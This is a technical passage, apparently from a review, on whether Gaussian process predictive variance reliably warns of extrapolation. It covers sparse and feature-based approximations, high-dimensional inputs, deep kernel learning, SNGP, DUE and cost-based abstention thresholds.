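where ν is the smoothness, 3/2 or 5/2 for the kernels introduced earlier. That ratio is enough for the standard deviations between the measurements to become accurate. Far away, the interval depends on s² alone.

For the simplest Matérn kernel, s² exp(−r/ℓ) with ν = ½, the ratio is s²/ℓ. The table gives the predictive standard deviations for two priors with the same ratio, after exact measurements at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.

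| Input | s² = 1, ℓ = 1 | s² = 4, ℓ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Midway between two measurements | 0.2235 | 0.2236 |
| 0.1 beyond the last measurement | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 1 beyond | 0.93 | 1.25 |
| 10 beyond | 1.00 | 1.99 |

The two models make practically identical predictions between the measurements, but far away one model's interval is twice as wide as the other's. If the first prior is true, even unlimited exact measurements between 0 and 1 would typically make it only about 1.6 times as likely as the second.

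Kaufman and Shaby caution that the data still contain some information about each hyperparameter, and that maximum likelihood can estimate the length-scale well when it is short compared with the region. *Bayesian Fixed-domain Asymptotics for Covariance Parameters in a Gaussian Process Model* (2020) reports that dense data can in theory determine both hyperparameters when there are five or more inputs. But a grid with ten values for each of five inputs already requires 100,000 measurements.

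Widely spread data therefore help more than dense data in estimating the prior variance. Suppose the prior mean is known and the user has exact measurements so far apart that they are practically independent. If the user estimates the prior variance from them and then predicts at another distant input, the nominal 95 percent interval contains the true value 70 percent of the time with one measurement, 89 percent with five and 94 percent with thirty. A thousand measurements within a single length-scale can be less useful for estimating the variance than thirty spread over a hundred length-scales.

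Even then, the estimate describes only the region where the user measured. One function may follow the line y = x everywhere, while another follows it up to x = 1 and then levels off. Measurements between 0 and 1 are the same for both, so any method that uses only those measurements will fit the same hyperparameters and give the same interval at x = 10.

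## Does the warning survive the approximations used on large data sets?

The results so far assume that the software computes the GP's variance exactly. With n measurements, this means inverting an n × n matrix, which takes time proportional to n³ and memory proportional to n². With 100,000 measurements, the matrix alone fills 80 gigabytes. Deisenroth and Ng (2015), in *Distributed Gaussian Processes*, put the practical limit at about 10,000 measurements. Users with more data have to approximate, and with some approximations the variance no longer works as a warning, because it is largest near the data and falls to zero far away.

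### The relevance vector machine

The relevance vector machine (RVM), which Michael Tipping introduced in 2001, is a weighted sum of M fixed functions, called basis functions:

f(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_M φ_M(x)

Each weight w_j has an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance 1/α_j. The basis functions are usually bumps centred on the training inputs. Training chooses the α_j by maximizing the marginal likelihood, which drives many of them to infinity. A weight with no prior variance stays at zero, so its bump drops out. The remaining bumps are called the relevance vectors, and predictions take little computation if there are only a few.

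A weighted sum with Gaussian weights is also a GP. Its prior variance at x is Σ φ_j(x)²/α_j, which is zero far from the centres of the bumps. With φ∗ for the column of basis functions at the new input, Φ for the matrix with one row of basis functions per training input, and A for the diagonal matrix of the α_j, conditioning on the data gives

predictive variance = φ∗ᵀ (A + ΦᵀΦ/σ²)⁻¹ φ∗

As with KRLS, the variance falls to zero far from the data, because φ∗ goes to zero away from the centres. The interval for a new measurement shrinks until it reflects only the noise. The model still reverts to its prior, but this prior has no variance there.

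Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela (2005), in *Healing the Relevance Vector Machine through Augmentation*, point out that this prior is odd because its bumps are where the user happened to measure, so the model assumes that the function is flat elsewhere.

Their repair adds one more bump for each prediction, centred on the new input. Its weight has a prior variance of 1/α∗, and training does not change. The variance becomes

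repaired variance = RVM variance + e² / (α∗ + s)

Here e is the part of the new bump's height at x∗ that the existing bumps cannot reproduce, and s measures how much the training data constrain the new weight. Far from the data, e is 1 and s is 0, so the added variance is 1/α∗.

Far from the data, the new bump does not help explain the measurements, so choosing α∗ by maximum likelihood would usually remove the bump and bring back the original problem. Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela instead set 1/α∗ to the variance of the observed outputs.

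The next table uses the one-observation example, with a prior variance and length-scale of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01. The RVM has a single bump of width 1 at the observation, and the bump's weight and the added weight each have a prior variance of 1.

| Distance from the observation | Standard deviation, RVM | Repaired RVM | Exact GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
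| 2 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela compared the three models on Boston house prices, with 13 inputs and about 455 training cases, and on a simulated robot arm, with 8 inputs and 2,000 training cases. They repeated each test on ten splits of the data. Their main score is the negative log density, which is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the model gave to the true value. It penalizes both inaccurate predictions and intervals of the wrong width. Lower scores are better, and scores can be negative.

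| Data set and score | RVM | Repaired RVM | Full GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, squared error | 0.138 | 0.135 | 0.092 |
| House prices, negative log density | 0.469 | 0.408 | 0.219 |
| Robot arm, squared error | 0.0043 | 0.0040 | 0.0024 |
| Robot arm, negative log density | −1.22 | −1.33 | −1.74 |

On the house prices, the repair significantly improved the density score but not the squared error, so the gain came from better uncertainty. But it closed less than a quarter of the gap to the full GP on either data set. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from too few bumps, an average of 27 for the house prices and 252 for the robot arm. The test cases came from the same data as the training cases, so these scores are weak evidence of how much the repair helps far from the data.

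The repaired model needs the whole training set for every prediction, so it loses much of the RVM's speed. Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela present it to explain the fault rather than for practical use, and they advise anyone who needs the variance not to use the RVM.

The same fault, a latent variance that goes to zero far from the data, would be harder to notice in classification because the predicted probability still goes to one half there. But the variance can no longer be used to distinguish an unfamiliar input from one on a well-sampled class boundary.

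### Sparse approximations

The most common approximation in machine learning is probably the sparse GP, according to *Sequential Inference for Gaussian Processes* (2026). It summarizes the n data points through the function's values at m representative inputs, called inducing inputs, where m is much smaller than n. Computation grows as nm² instead of n³.

Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen (2005), in *A Unifying View of Sparse Approximate Gaussian Process Regression*, show that many of these methods amount to exact inference with a modified prior, which makes their behaviour far from the data easy to read off. Let k_u be the column of covariances between the new input and the inducing inputs, K_u the matrix of covariances among the inducing inputs, and K_un the matrix of covariances between the inducing and the training inputs. Write S for (K_u + K_un K_unᵀ/σ²)⁻¹. The oldest method, the subset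 of regressors, gives

predictive variance = k_uᵀ S k_u

This method treats the function as completely determined by its values at the inducing inputs. Every term in the predictive variance contains k_u, so the variance goes to zero far from the inducing inputs, as it does in the RVM.

The deterministic training conditional (DTC) keeps the same predictive mean but adds back what the inducing values leave undetermined:

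predictive variance = k(x∗, x∗) − k_uᵀ K_u⁻¹ k_u + k_uᵀ S k_u

Far from the inducing inputs, only the prior variance k(x∗, x∗) remains. Both methods have the same order of computational complexity, so Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen see no computational reason to use the cruder one.

Two later methods also keep the prior term. The fully independent training conditional (FITC) treats the variance that the inducing values leave unexplained at each training input as extra noise on that measurement. Titsias's 2009 variational method makes the same predictions as DTC given the same hyperparameters and inducing inputs, but it has a better criterion for choosing them, a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood of the exact GP.

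Even when an approximation restores the prior variance far from the data, its variance can still be wrong elsewhere. Suppose the only observation is at x = 0 and the only inducing input is poorly placed at x = 1.

| Input | Subset of regressors | DTC and variational | FITC | Exact GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
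| 4 | 0.002 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At x = 1, where there is no measurement, the variational method gives a fifth of the correct standard deviation. *Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* (2024) describes this fault and warns that inducing inputs are more likely to end up far from the data when there are many input variables. It builds on *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes* (Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues, 2022), which adds a variance for the error caused by limited computation. With fixed hyperparameters, the total variance is never below the exact GP's.

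A further method, the Nyström approximation, can even return a negative variance. In this example it gives −1.65 at x = 0.

The approximations also affect the fitted hyperparameters, and therefore the width at which the interval levels off far from the data. Bauer, van der Wilk and Rasmussen (2016), in *Understanding Probabilistic Sparse Gaussian Process Approximations*, found that FITC tends to underestimate the noise variance, sometimes to almost zero, because its extra noise term can account for the scatter instead. This would mislead a user who relies on the fitted noise to separate random scatter from missing data. The variational method tends to overestimate the noise. In one test, Bauer and colleagues started both methods with an inducing input on each of 100 training inputs, where both match the exact GP. The variational method stayed there, but FITC moved away and placed several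 inducing inputs on top of one another.

### The tighter variational method of 2025

*Tighter sparse variational Gaussian processes* (Bui, Ashman and Turner, 2025) reduces the variational method's bias by relaxing one of its assumptions. Let d be the variance left at a training input once the inducing values are known. The standard criterion subtracts d/(2σ²) for each training input, whereas the new one subtracts only ½ ln(1 + d/σ²). If d is ten times the noise variance σ², the penalty falls from 5 to 1.2. This weakens the incentive during training to shrink the penalty by raising the noise variance or lowering the prior variance. *New Bounds for Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes* (Titsias, 2025) relaxes the same assumption and also reports less bias in the hyperparameters.

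The prediction formula still contains the prior variance, so the predicted variance still returns to the prior variance far from the data. In theory the new method subtracts one more term from the variance, but this term vanishes there. Bui and colleagues drop it from their predictions because leaving it out made practically no difference to accuracy on three data sets and cut the prediction time on the largest from 21 seconds to 0.05 seconds.

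Far from the data, the saturation level of the uncertainty changes. On a small one-dimensional data set with five inducing inputs, the fitted prior variance rose from 0.087 to 0.107, which makes the function's interval there about 11 percent wider. On eight larger data sets, the new method was significantly better on three and equal or slightly better on the rest. Those tests used random splits, so they did not test whether the wider interval better matches the errors in extrapolation.

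### Combining many small models

Deisenroth and Ng examine another way to save time, which is to divide the data among M small GPs, called experts, and multiply their predicted distributions together. The reciprocals of the variances then add up:

1 / combined variance = Σ 1/v_j

where v_j is the variance from expert j. Far from the data, every expert returns the prior variance s², so the combined variance is s²/M. With 100 experts, the standard deviation is a tenth of what it should be, because the formula counts the same prior 100 times. The Bayesian committee machine, which Volker Tresp proposed in 2000, subtracts (M − 1)/s² from the sum, and the variance returns to s².

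### Cosine features

Wei and colleagues approximated the GP with random Fourier features, which are cosine waves with frequencies drawn at random from the kernel's spectral density. The model is again a weighted sum, but cosines do not fade with distance, so the prior variance is about right everywhere and the problem appears only after the model is fitted to data.

In a model with a single frequency, f(x) = a cos x + b sin x, where a and b each have a prior variance of 1, the prior variance of f is 1 at every input. Exact measurements at 0 and 1 determine both a and b, so the predictive variance is zero at x = 1,000.

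In a model built from random cosines, the predictive variance averaged over a long stretch of distant inputs is the prior variance times the average share of the weights' variance that remains after fitting. Each measurement can constrain at most one independent combination of weights, so 100 measurements leave at least 90 percent of the average distant variance in a model with 1,000 cosines. With 1,000 or more measurements, the guaranteed minimum is zero.

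Wang, Gehring and colleagues (2017), in *Batched Large-scale Bayesian Optimization in High-dimensional Spaces*, observed this pattern and named it variance starvation. With 1,000 Fourier features, their intervals were reasonable after 100 observations, worse after 1,000 and far too narrow after 5,000. Choosing the frequencies by a fixed rule does not necessarily help. Li, Balakirsky and Mak (2023), in *Trigonometric Quadrature Fourier Features for Scalable Gaussian Process Regression*, found variance starvation with one such rule and somewhat less of it with another.

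DTC's remedy does not work here. It adds the difference between the kernel's prior variance and that of the approximation, which is close to zero for cosine features. Wilson, Borovitskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Sampling Functions from Gaussian Process Posteriors*, instead use the cosines only to draw a random function from the prior. They then correct the draw with the original kernel:

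corrected draw = prior draw + k∗ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (**y** − simulated measurements of the prior draw)

Far from the data, k∗ vanishes, so the draws spread as widely as draws from the prior. The user can avoid the large matrix by basing the correction on inducing inputs.

### An explicit term for the approximation error

Neither of these approaches gives an engineer a guaranteed error bound. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* derives one for cosines and sines on a regular grid of frequencies, keeping those with the largest weights in the kernel. Let Pf be the part of the true function that the retained frequencies can represent. With the chosen probability, at every input in the region of interest,

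|error| ≤ |f − Pf| + β × standard deviation

The first term is the approximation error. The factor β contains the norm bound B and a noise factor, as for an exact GP, plus an allowance for the approximation error at the training inputs. For the squared exponential kernel, the first term is at most 2B times the square root of the total discarded weight. A user can therefore set a target error in advance and keep enough frequencies to meet it. In simulations of a pendulum, a controller with this bound explored about as well as one with an exact GP, and its computing time hardly grew with the amount of data.

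The guarantee covers only a bounded region, because a regular grid of frequencies makes the kernel periodic. In the pendulum test, the period was 1.2 times the width of the region. One input ran from −3 to 3, so its period was 7.2, and a query 7.2 units from a measurement would get the same small variance as the measured input. The repetition also puts the two ends of the region only 1.2 units apart. With a length-scale of 1, a measurement at −3 would have a correlation of about 0.49 with the function at 3, compared with almost zero under the original kernel. The period therefore has to exceed the region's width by several length-scales.

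### Querying a distant input

Users can test their software by computing the variance at an input a hundred length-scales from all the data. With a squared exponential or Matérn kernel, an exact GP would return the prior variance. They should subtract the noise variance if the software includes it, and try several distant inputs, because the variance from cosine features goes up and down. With a prior standard deviation of 1, the results should be as follows.

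| Approximation | Standard deviation far from the data |
|---|---|
| RVM, subset of regressors | 0 |
| 100 experts, uncorrected | 0.1 |
| Random cosines, more data than features | can be far below 1 |
| Deterministic trigonometric features | repeats the values inside the region |
| DTC, FITC, variational, committee machine | 1 |

For a neural network with a GP output layer, the distance that matters is the one between the inputs to that layer.

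An approximation can pass this test and still be overconfident closer to the data, as the variational method was at x = 1. To check for this, a user can pick some inputs one or two length-scales from the data and fit an exact GP to the few thousand measurements nearest to each, using the approximation's hyperparameters. If the omitted measurements are all many length-scales from the input, including them would hardly change the exact variance, so an approximate variance well below the exact one is too small.

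## Does distance still mean unfamiliarity with many inputs or learned features?

A GP's variance can flag unfamiliar points only if they lie farther from the data, measured in length-scales, than familiar points do. This is usually true with one or two input variables. With a hundred, even two points from the same source are far apart. For photographs or sentences, the distance between the raw inputs has little to do with what they show or mean.

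### A hundred inputs

Suppose the training inputs are points in D dimensions with independent standard normal coordinates. The squared distance between two such points averages 2D. In 100 dimensions, the points are therefore about 14 apart, and the distance rarely differs from that by more than 2. Under the squared exponential kernel with a length-scale of 1, their correlation is about e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Every new point gets almost exactly the prior mean and variance, however typical it is, so the variance can't distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

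With a length-scale of 10, the typical correlation is e⁻¹, or about 0.37, so the measurements inform predictions again. The next table gives the standard deviation after ten measurements, assuming a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.01, and every distance equal to its typical value.

| New input | Distance from the training points | Standard deviation, length-scale 1 | Standard deviation, length-scale 10 |
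|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 14.1 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| One coordinate at 6, the rest typical | 15.3 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Every coordinate with twice the usual spread | 22.4 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Every coordinate exactly average | 10.0 | 1.00 | 0.39 |

The longer length-scale restores the warning for an input that is unusual in every coordinate. There is still almost no warning for an input that is unusual in only one coordinate, even though a value six standard deviations from the average would alarm most people. The anomaly adds 1.2 to the distance, which is about as much as distances vary between typical points.

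The last row shows a point at the exact centre, which is extremely unusual because typical points lie about 10 from the centre and practically never within 5 of it. A comparable image would be a photograph in which every pixel has its average colour across the dataset. Yet the central point is closer to the training points than they are to one another, and it gets by far the lowest standard deviation. That is reasonable if the function is smooth, because the centre lies between the measurements, but it would mislead a user who wants to know whether an input resembles the data.

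Giving each input its own length-scale helps reveal an anomaly in a single input if that input affected the output in the training data, because its fitted length-scale will then be short. If the input had no effect in the training data, an extreme value can go unnoticed, as with pressure in the earlier example.

### Longer length-scales for more inputs

*Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi, 2024) studied this problem in Bayesian optimization, where a GP guides the search for the maximum of a function that takes a lot of time or money to measure. In its example, with 24 inputs between 0 and 1 and a length-scale of 0.5, two random points are about four length-scales apart and have a correlation of roughly 0.0003. Even 5,000 points were practically independent under the model, which reverted to its prior between them.

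Researchers had often blamed poor results with many inputs on search rules that pick high-variance points along the edges of the region. Hvarfner and colleagues prove that the most common rule, expected improvement, instead stays close to the best point found so far when the measurements are nearly independent and the variance is equally high almost everywhere. This rule picks the point with the largest average gain over the best value so far. If that value is one prior standard deviation above the prior mean, the next point must have a correlation of at least 0.54 with the best point, which puts it within 1.1 length-scales under the squared exponential kernel.

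Their remedy is to let the length-scale grow with the square root of the number of inputs. Distances between points grow at the same rate, so the typical correlation stays constant. They build this scaling into a prior, so the data can still change the length-scale. In *BO-Arena*, Doumont, Christie and colleagues (2026) trace versions of the idea back to software from 2021 and still describe the method as state of the art. They compared search methods on six problems with 60 to 6,392 inputs and found no compelling evidence that more complex models, such as Bayesian neural networks, do better than a well-implemented GP on such problems.

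These comparisons score the best value found, so they are only indirect evidence of how well the variance works as a warning. The longer length-scale also has a drawback outside the data. In the example with 100 inputs, nearly all values of each coordinate lie between −3 and 3, and a length-scale of 10 is longer than that range. Along any one coordinate, the model therefore extends a trend with little uncertainty, like the GPs with very long length-scales described earlier.

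### Kernels on learned features

For photographs and text, no choice of length-scale makes raw distances meaningful. Shifting a picture of fine stripes by one pixel changes almost every number in it and nothing that a person would notice, while adding the word "not" to a sentence changes very little of it and can reverse its meaning. Practitioners therefore put the GP on features, the numbers that a neural network computes from an input. If h(x) is the column of features for input x, the kernel becomes

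k( h(x), h(x′) )

where k can be any ordinary kernel. In deep kernel learning, the user trains the network and the GP together by maximizing the marginal likelihood, as if the network's weights were additional hyperparameters.

*The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, by Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), explains why this can go wrong. Multiplying the prior variance and the noise variance by the same factor c changes the first term of the log marginal likelihood, which measures the fit to the data, from −β/2 to −β/(2c), and subtracts (n/2) ln c from the second. The total is largest when β/c = n. At the best fit, the first term is therefore −n/2 whatever the kernel, and the choice of features can change the total only through the determinant in the second term. For two inputs with correlation ρ and little noise, this determinant is proportional to 1 − ρ², so training favours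 features that bring inputs close together.

A network can exploit this much more than an ordinary kernel with three hyperparameters can. Ober and colleagues combined a GP with a small network of about 5,000 weights and fitted it to 200 points with one input. The resulting curve was jagged and extrapolated wildly, and the correlation between inputs was close to 1 across the whole plot. A plain GP fitted the same data smoothly. The network alone also gave a smooth fit, apart from mild overfitting, so adding the GP made the network worse. Training on small random batches of data reduced the problem, and a fully Bayesian treatment of the weights could avoid it.

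Correlations this high also remove the warning about extrapolation. If the function's value at a new input has a prior correlation of 0.99 with a single noise-free measurement, its predictive standard deviation can't exceed about 14 percent of the prior standard deviation, however far apart the two raw inputs are.

### Feature collapse

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, describe the consequence for unfamiliar inputs. Feature collapse occurs when a network maps familiar and unfamiliar inputs to the same features. The GP's variance is then correct in terms of the features it receives, but the information that would have raised it is already gone.

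For example, suppose a network has two inputs but its only feature is the first, because the second was always near zero during training and did not help with prediction. The new point (0, 100) then has the same feature as (0, 0). If the user has measured the function at (0, 0), with the same noise as in the earlier examples, the standard deviation is 0.10 at both points.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained a classifier on two clusters of points in a plane. An unconstrained network mapped the whole plane onto a line, and a point far from both clusters ended up on top of one. Classification training gives the network no reason to avoid this, because its features only have to separate the known classes and may carry no information about anything else.

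### Limiting how much a network distorts distances

The best-known repair is the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. They begin with a worst-case argument. A classifier knows nothing about the true classes of inputs unlike its training data. If those classes may be as unfavourable as possible, the prediction with the smallest worst-case loss is

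p × the model's usual prediction + (1 − p) × equal probabilities for all classes

where p is the probability that the input comes from the same source as the training data. To approximate this, a model needs some measure of how far an input is from the data. The assumption is pessimistic. In a longer paper, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) concede that if a model knows trucks and the unfamiliar input is a pickup, leaning towards "truck" is sensible.

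SNGP changes two parts of an ordinary network. The first change limits how much each layer can distort distances. Many modern networks consist of residual layers, which add a correction g(x) to their input x. Suppose the correction is never very sensitive to the input, so that for any two inputs

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ α |x − x′|

with α below 1. By the triangle inequality, the layer's outputs are then at least (1 − α) and at most (1 + α) times as far apart as its inputs. After L layers,

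(1 − α)ᴸ |x − x′| ≤ |h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ (1 + α)ᴸ |x − x′|

The lower bound rules out complete collapse. At every training step, the software estimates the spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. If the norm exceeds a chosen limit, the software scales the matrix down.

The guarantee is weak unless α is small. With ten layers and α = 0.1, the network can shrink a distance to 35 percent of its original length or stretch it to 2.6 times that length. With α = 0.5, it can shrink one distance to a thousandth of its original length and stretch another to 58 times its original length. But a smaller α leaves the network less able to learn. In the 2022 paper, Liu and colleagues call strict preservation of distance "both impossible and likely undesirable", partly because a network usually has fewer features than inputs. They treat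 the limit as a setting to tune on validation data.

The second change replaces the output layer with an approximate GP on the features, using 1,024 random cosine waves in the way described in the previous section. If φ(x) is the column of cosine values for input x, the output is φ(x)ᵀ**b**, where the weights **b** have independent normal priors. The user trains the whole network in the usual way and then makes one more pass through the training data to build up the matrix

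A = I + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φ(xᵢ) φ(xᵢ)ᵀ

where pᵢ is the predicted probability of one of two classes for training example i. The variance of the output at a new input x∗ is φ(x∗)ᵀA⁻¹φ(x∗). This is Laplace's method, which replaces the distribution of the weights with a Gaussian centred on their most probable values.

The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) makes this variance depend on the classifier's confidence as well as on distance. A hundred training examples with identical features reduce the variance at that point from 1 to 0.04 if the classifier gives each a probability of 0.5, but only to 0.91 if it gives each a probability of 0.999. The most confidently classified training examples can therefore have almost as much variance as a completely unfamiliar input.

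The class probability still distinguishes them because it also depends on the mean. SNGP divides the mean output by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the variance, before converting it to a probability. If the mean is 4, the probability is 0.98 with no variance and 0.97 with a variance of 1. When the features move away from the data and the mean returns to zero, the probability falls to 0.5. With a prior variance of 1, most of the drop in probability that warns of extrapolation comes from the change in the mean.

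### Detection results from 2020 to 2022

The standard test was whether a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, could recognize pictures of house numbers (SVHN) as unfamiliar. A harder version used CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs in a hundred other classes. In 2020, Liu and colleagues measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector. SNGP scored 0.990 on house numbers and 0.905 on CIFAR-100. An ensemble of ten networks scored 0.964 and 0.888, and a GP layer without the limit on distortion scored 0.976 and 0.887.

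The 2022 paper tested each change separately on more tasks and reported AUROC, the detection measure defined earlier. In the last two rows, the inputs to detect are requests outside a chatbot's services and DNA sequences from bacteria discovered later than those in the training data.

| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Plain network | Limited distortion only | GP layer only | SNGP (both) | Ensemble of plain networks |
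|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.947 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.902 | 0.902 | 0.914 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.795 | 0.793 | 0.797 | 0.798 | 0.814 |
| Chatbot requests | 0.897 | 0.922 | 0.941 | 0.969 | 0.964 |
| Bacterial DNA | 0.640 | 0.658 | 0.654 | 0.672 | 0.671 |

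On photographs, the GP layer accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Adding a limit on distortion made no difference beyond the variation between training runs. The limit clearly helped with chatbot requests and helped a little with DNA, although no method detected unfamiliar bacteria well. The benefit found on photographs in 2020 may have depended on details of the training or on the uncertainty score, which differed between the two papers.

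Van Amersfoort and colleagues combined the limit on distortion with a GP based on inducing inputs, and called the method deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE). They avoided random cosines because of the variance starvation described in the previous section. Unlike SNGP, DUE also applies the limit to batch normalization layers, which rescale features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that these layers can stretch distances up to about twelvefold in trained networks, so limiting only the other layers does not bound the distortion of the whole network.

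DUE has 640 features, so typical inputs could again be many length-scales apart. It therefore sets the initial length-scale to the average distance between the features of training examples, much as Hvarfner and colleagues scale theirs with the number of inputs. Ten inducing inputs were enough for CIFAR-10, and the model ran only 3 percent slower than an ordinary network.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues compared two deep kernel methods with and without the constraint, again on CIFAR-10 and house numbers, to show that it matters. Adding the constraint raised one method's AUROC from 0.498, no better than guessing, to 0.959. The other method, which became DUE, rose from 0.876 to 0.958. However, the unconstrained versions also used an older type of network without residual layers. In the table above, a residual network with a GP layer and no limit on distortion scored 0.964 on the same task, so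 the type of network may explain much of the improvement, although the GP layers also differ.

### Are input distances the ones to preserve?

SNGP limits how much the network can distort distances between raw inputs. On two-dimensional test problems, its uncertainty closely resembles that of an exact GP, while a GP layer without the limit gives low uncertainty far from the data. But in these problems, a point's position in the plane defines whether it is unfamiliar, so distance between inputs is the right measure by construction. For photographs, the corresponding distance is between pixel values.

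Liu and colleagues (2022) compare surface distance, such as the difference in pixels, with semantic distance, the difference in meaning. They show that a network that preserves surface distance also preserves semantic distance, though more loosely. If a small edit changes a sentence's meaning a hundred times more than its surface, the guaranteed minimum separation between the two versions' features is a hundred times smaller relative to the change in meaning than relative to the change in surface. The two versions can't have identical features, but their features may be so close, relative to the GP's length-scale, that the GP treats the sentences as the same.

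The opposite mismatch causes false alarms. The lower bound applies to every pair of inputs, including two that differ greatly in pixels but have the same meaning, such as the striped picture and its shifted copy. A strict lower bound forces the network to keep them apart, and the GP may then give the copy a high variance. This may be why preserving distances added so little on photographs. A network that recognizes objects has to ignore many large differences in pixels, and it preserves distance less as it ignores more of them.

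Data augmentation addresses the problem more directly. The network trains on copies of each image altered in ways that do not change its meaning, so it learns to ignore those alterations. Liu and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs. Augmentation raised the AUROC of the network with only a GP layer from 0.964 to 0.978, and adding the limit on distortion then gave 0.976. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, the limit may still have helped, since the AUROC was 0.870 with it and 0.855 without it, but results varied by more than 0.02 between training runs. For photographs, augmentation helped at least as much as preserving distances between pixels.

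Augmentation requires knowing which changes to an input are harmless, and this is much harder to know for DNA than for photographs. When nobody knows, a general limit on distortion may be the best protection.

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey by Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), still treats ensembles of independently trained networks as the standard to beat. It rates SNGP medium to high for detecting unfamiliar inputs. It rates DUE high, meaning comparable to ensembles, along with two related methods that measure distance or density among the features without a GP. These ratings are approximate and rest mainly on papers by the methods' own developers. The survey also repeats a 2022 study's warning that such methods are sensitive to the choice of network and training procedure.

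### Gaussian processes on a pretrained model

Another option is to take features from a model already trained on far more data. *GP-Adapter* (Saito, Ogata and Hiroi, 2026) uses CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web so that a picture and its description get similar features. It leaves CLIP unchanged and adds GPs for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, using 16 example images per class.

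Each class has two GPs, both with a target of 1 for every example. The first uses a squared exponential kernel to compare a new image with the example images. The second uses a linear kernel to compare the new image with short descriptions of the class, such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name. The second kernel is linear because CLIP matches images to text by the angle between their features. The combined prediction gives the images a weight of 0.15 and the descriptions a weight of 0.85.

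For the warning, Saito and colleagues start with the highest class probability and multiply it by

1 + (v_max − v_min) / (v_max + v_min)

where v_max and v_min are the largest and smallest variances among the classes. A low score marks the image as unfamiliar. A familiar image should be close to the examples of its own class and far from the others, so its variances should differ widely. If they run from 0.2 to 1, the factor is 1.67. An unfamiliar image should be far from every class, and with variances from 0.9 to 1 the factor is 1.05.

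Setting every target to 1 is risky because, as Karvonen and Oates proved, identical targets can make the most likely length-scale infinite. Saito and colleagues avoid this by trying only length-scales up to 2 and rejecting any that fit the examples too well. Detection was worse without the rejection rule.

The method was tested on four collections of unfamiliar images, including plants and animals, outdoor scenes and textures. The last column gives the share of familiar images wrongly flagged as unfamiliar when the threshold is set to catch 95 percent of the unfamiliar ones. LoCoOp is a rival method that uses the same examples to tune the descriptions.

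| Method | Average AUROC | Familiar images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's own class probabilities | 0.908 | 43% |
| GP-Adapter | 0.921 | 36% |
| LoCoOp | 0.929 | 33% |
| GP-Adapter with LoCoOp | 0.936 | 30% |

The combination does best, but it would still wrongly flag almost a third of ordinary images. With four or fewer examples per class, GP-Adapter was no better than CLIP alone. When Saito and colleagues repeated the test with only 100 familiar classes, adding GP-Adapter to LoCoOp did not raise the average AUROC. They also chose the image weight and rejection rule that gave the best AUROC on these same test collections, so the figures may be slightly too high.

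The variance from the example images has little influence on the result. Combining the two predictions squares their weights, so the variance from the descriptions counts 32 times as much, before allowing for the different prior variances of the two GPs. With a linear kernel, the variance from the descriptions measures how far the image's features point away from those of the class descriptions. The improvement is therefore only weak evidence that unfamiliar pictures can be detected by their distance from the example images, which is the usual basis of a GP's warning.

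Feature quality mattered more than the GPs did. Using an older image network inside CLIP lowered GP-Adapter's average AUROC by 0.025, from 0.921 to 0.896. Adding the GPs to CLIP raised the AUROC by 0.014 with the newer network and by 0.006 with the older one.

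## Can a system act safely on the signal?

The variance is useful only if the system acts differently when it is high. A controller can avoid settings with uncertain outcomes, and a simulation can stop and run an accurate calculation. A model that needs little compute can pass hard cases to one that needs more, and a program that trains a language model can reduce rewards that rest on little evidence. Each of these systems needs a rule that turns the variance into a decision.

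### Setting a threshold from costs

Suppose an error larger than t costs C, and abstaining costs A. Acting on the prediction then has an expected cost of C times the probability of such an error. If errors are Gaussian with the reported standard deviation σ∗, acting is cheaper as long as

2Φ(−t/σ∗) < A/C

where Φ is again the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If a large error costs a hundred times as much as abstaining, the acceptable probability is 1 percent, and the user should abstain when σ∗ exceeds t/2.58. In the one-observation example with t = 1, this means acting only within 0.39 length-scales of the observation. If the cost instead grows as c times the squared error, the user should act when cσ∗² is below A.

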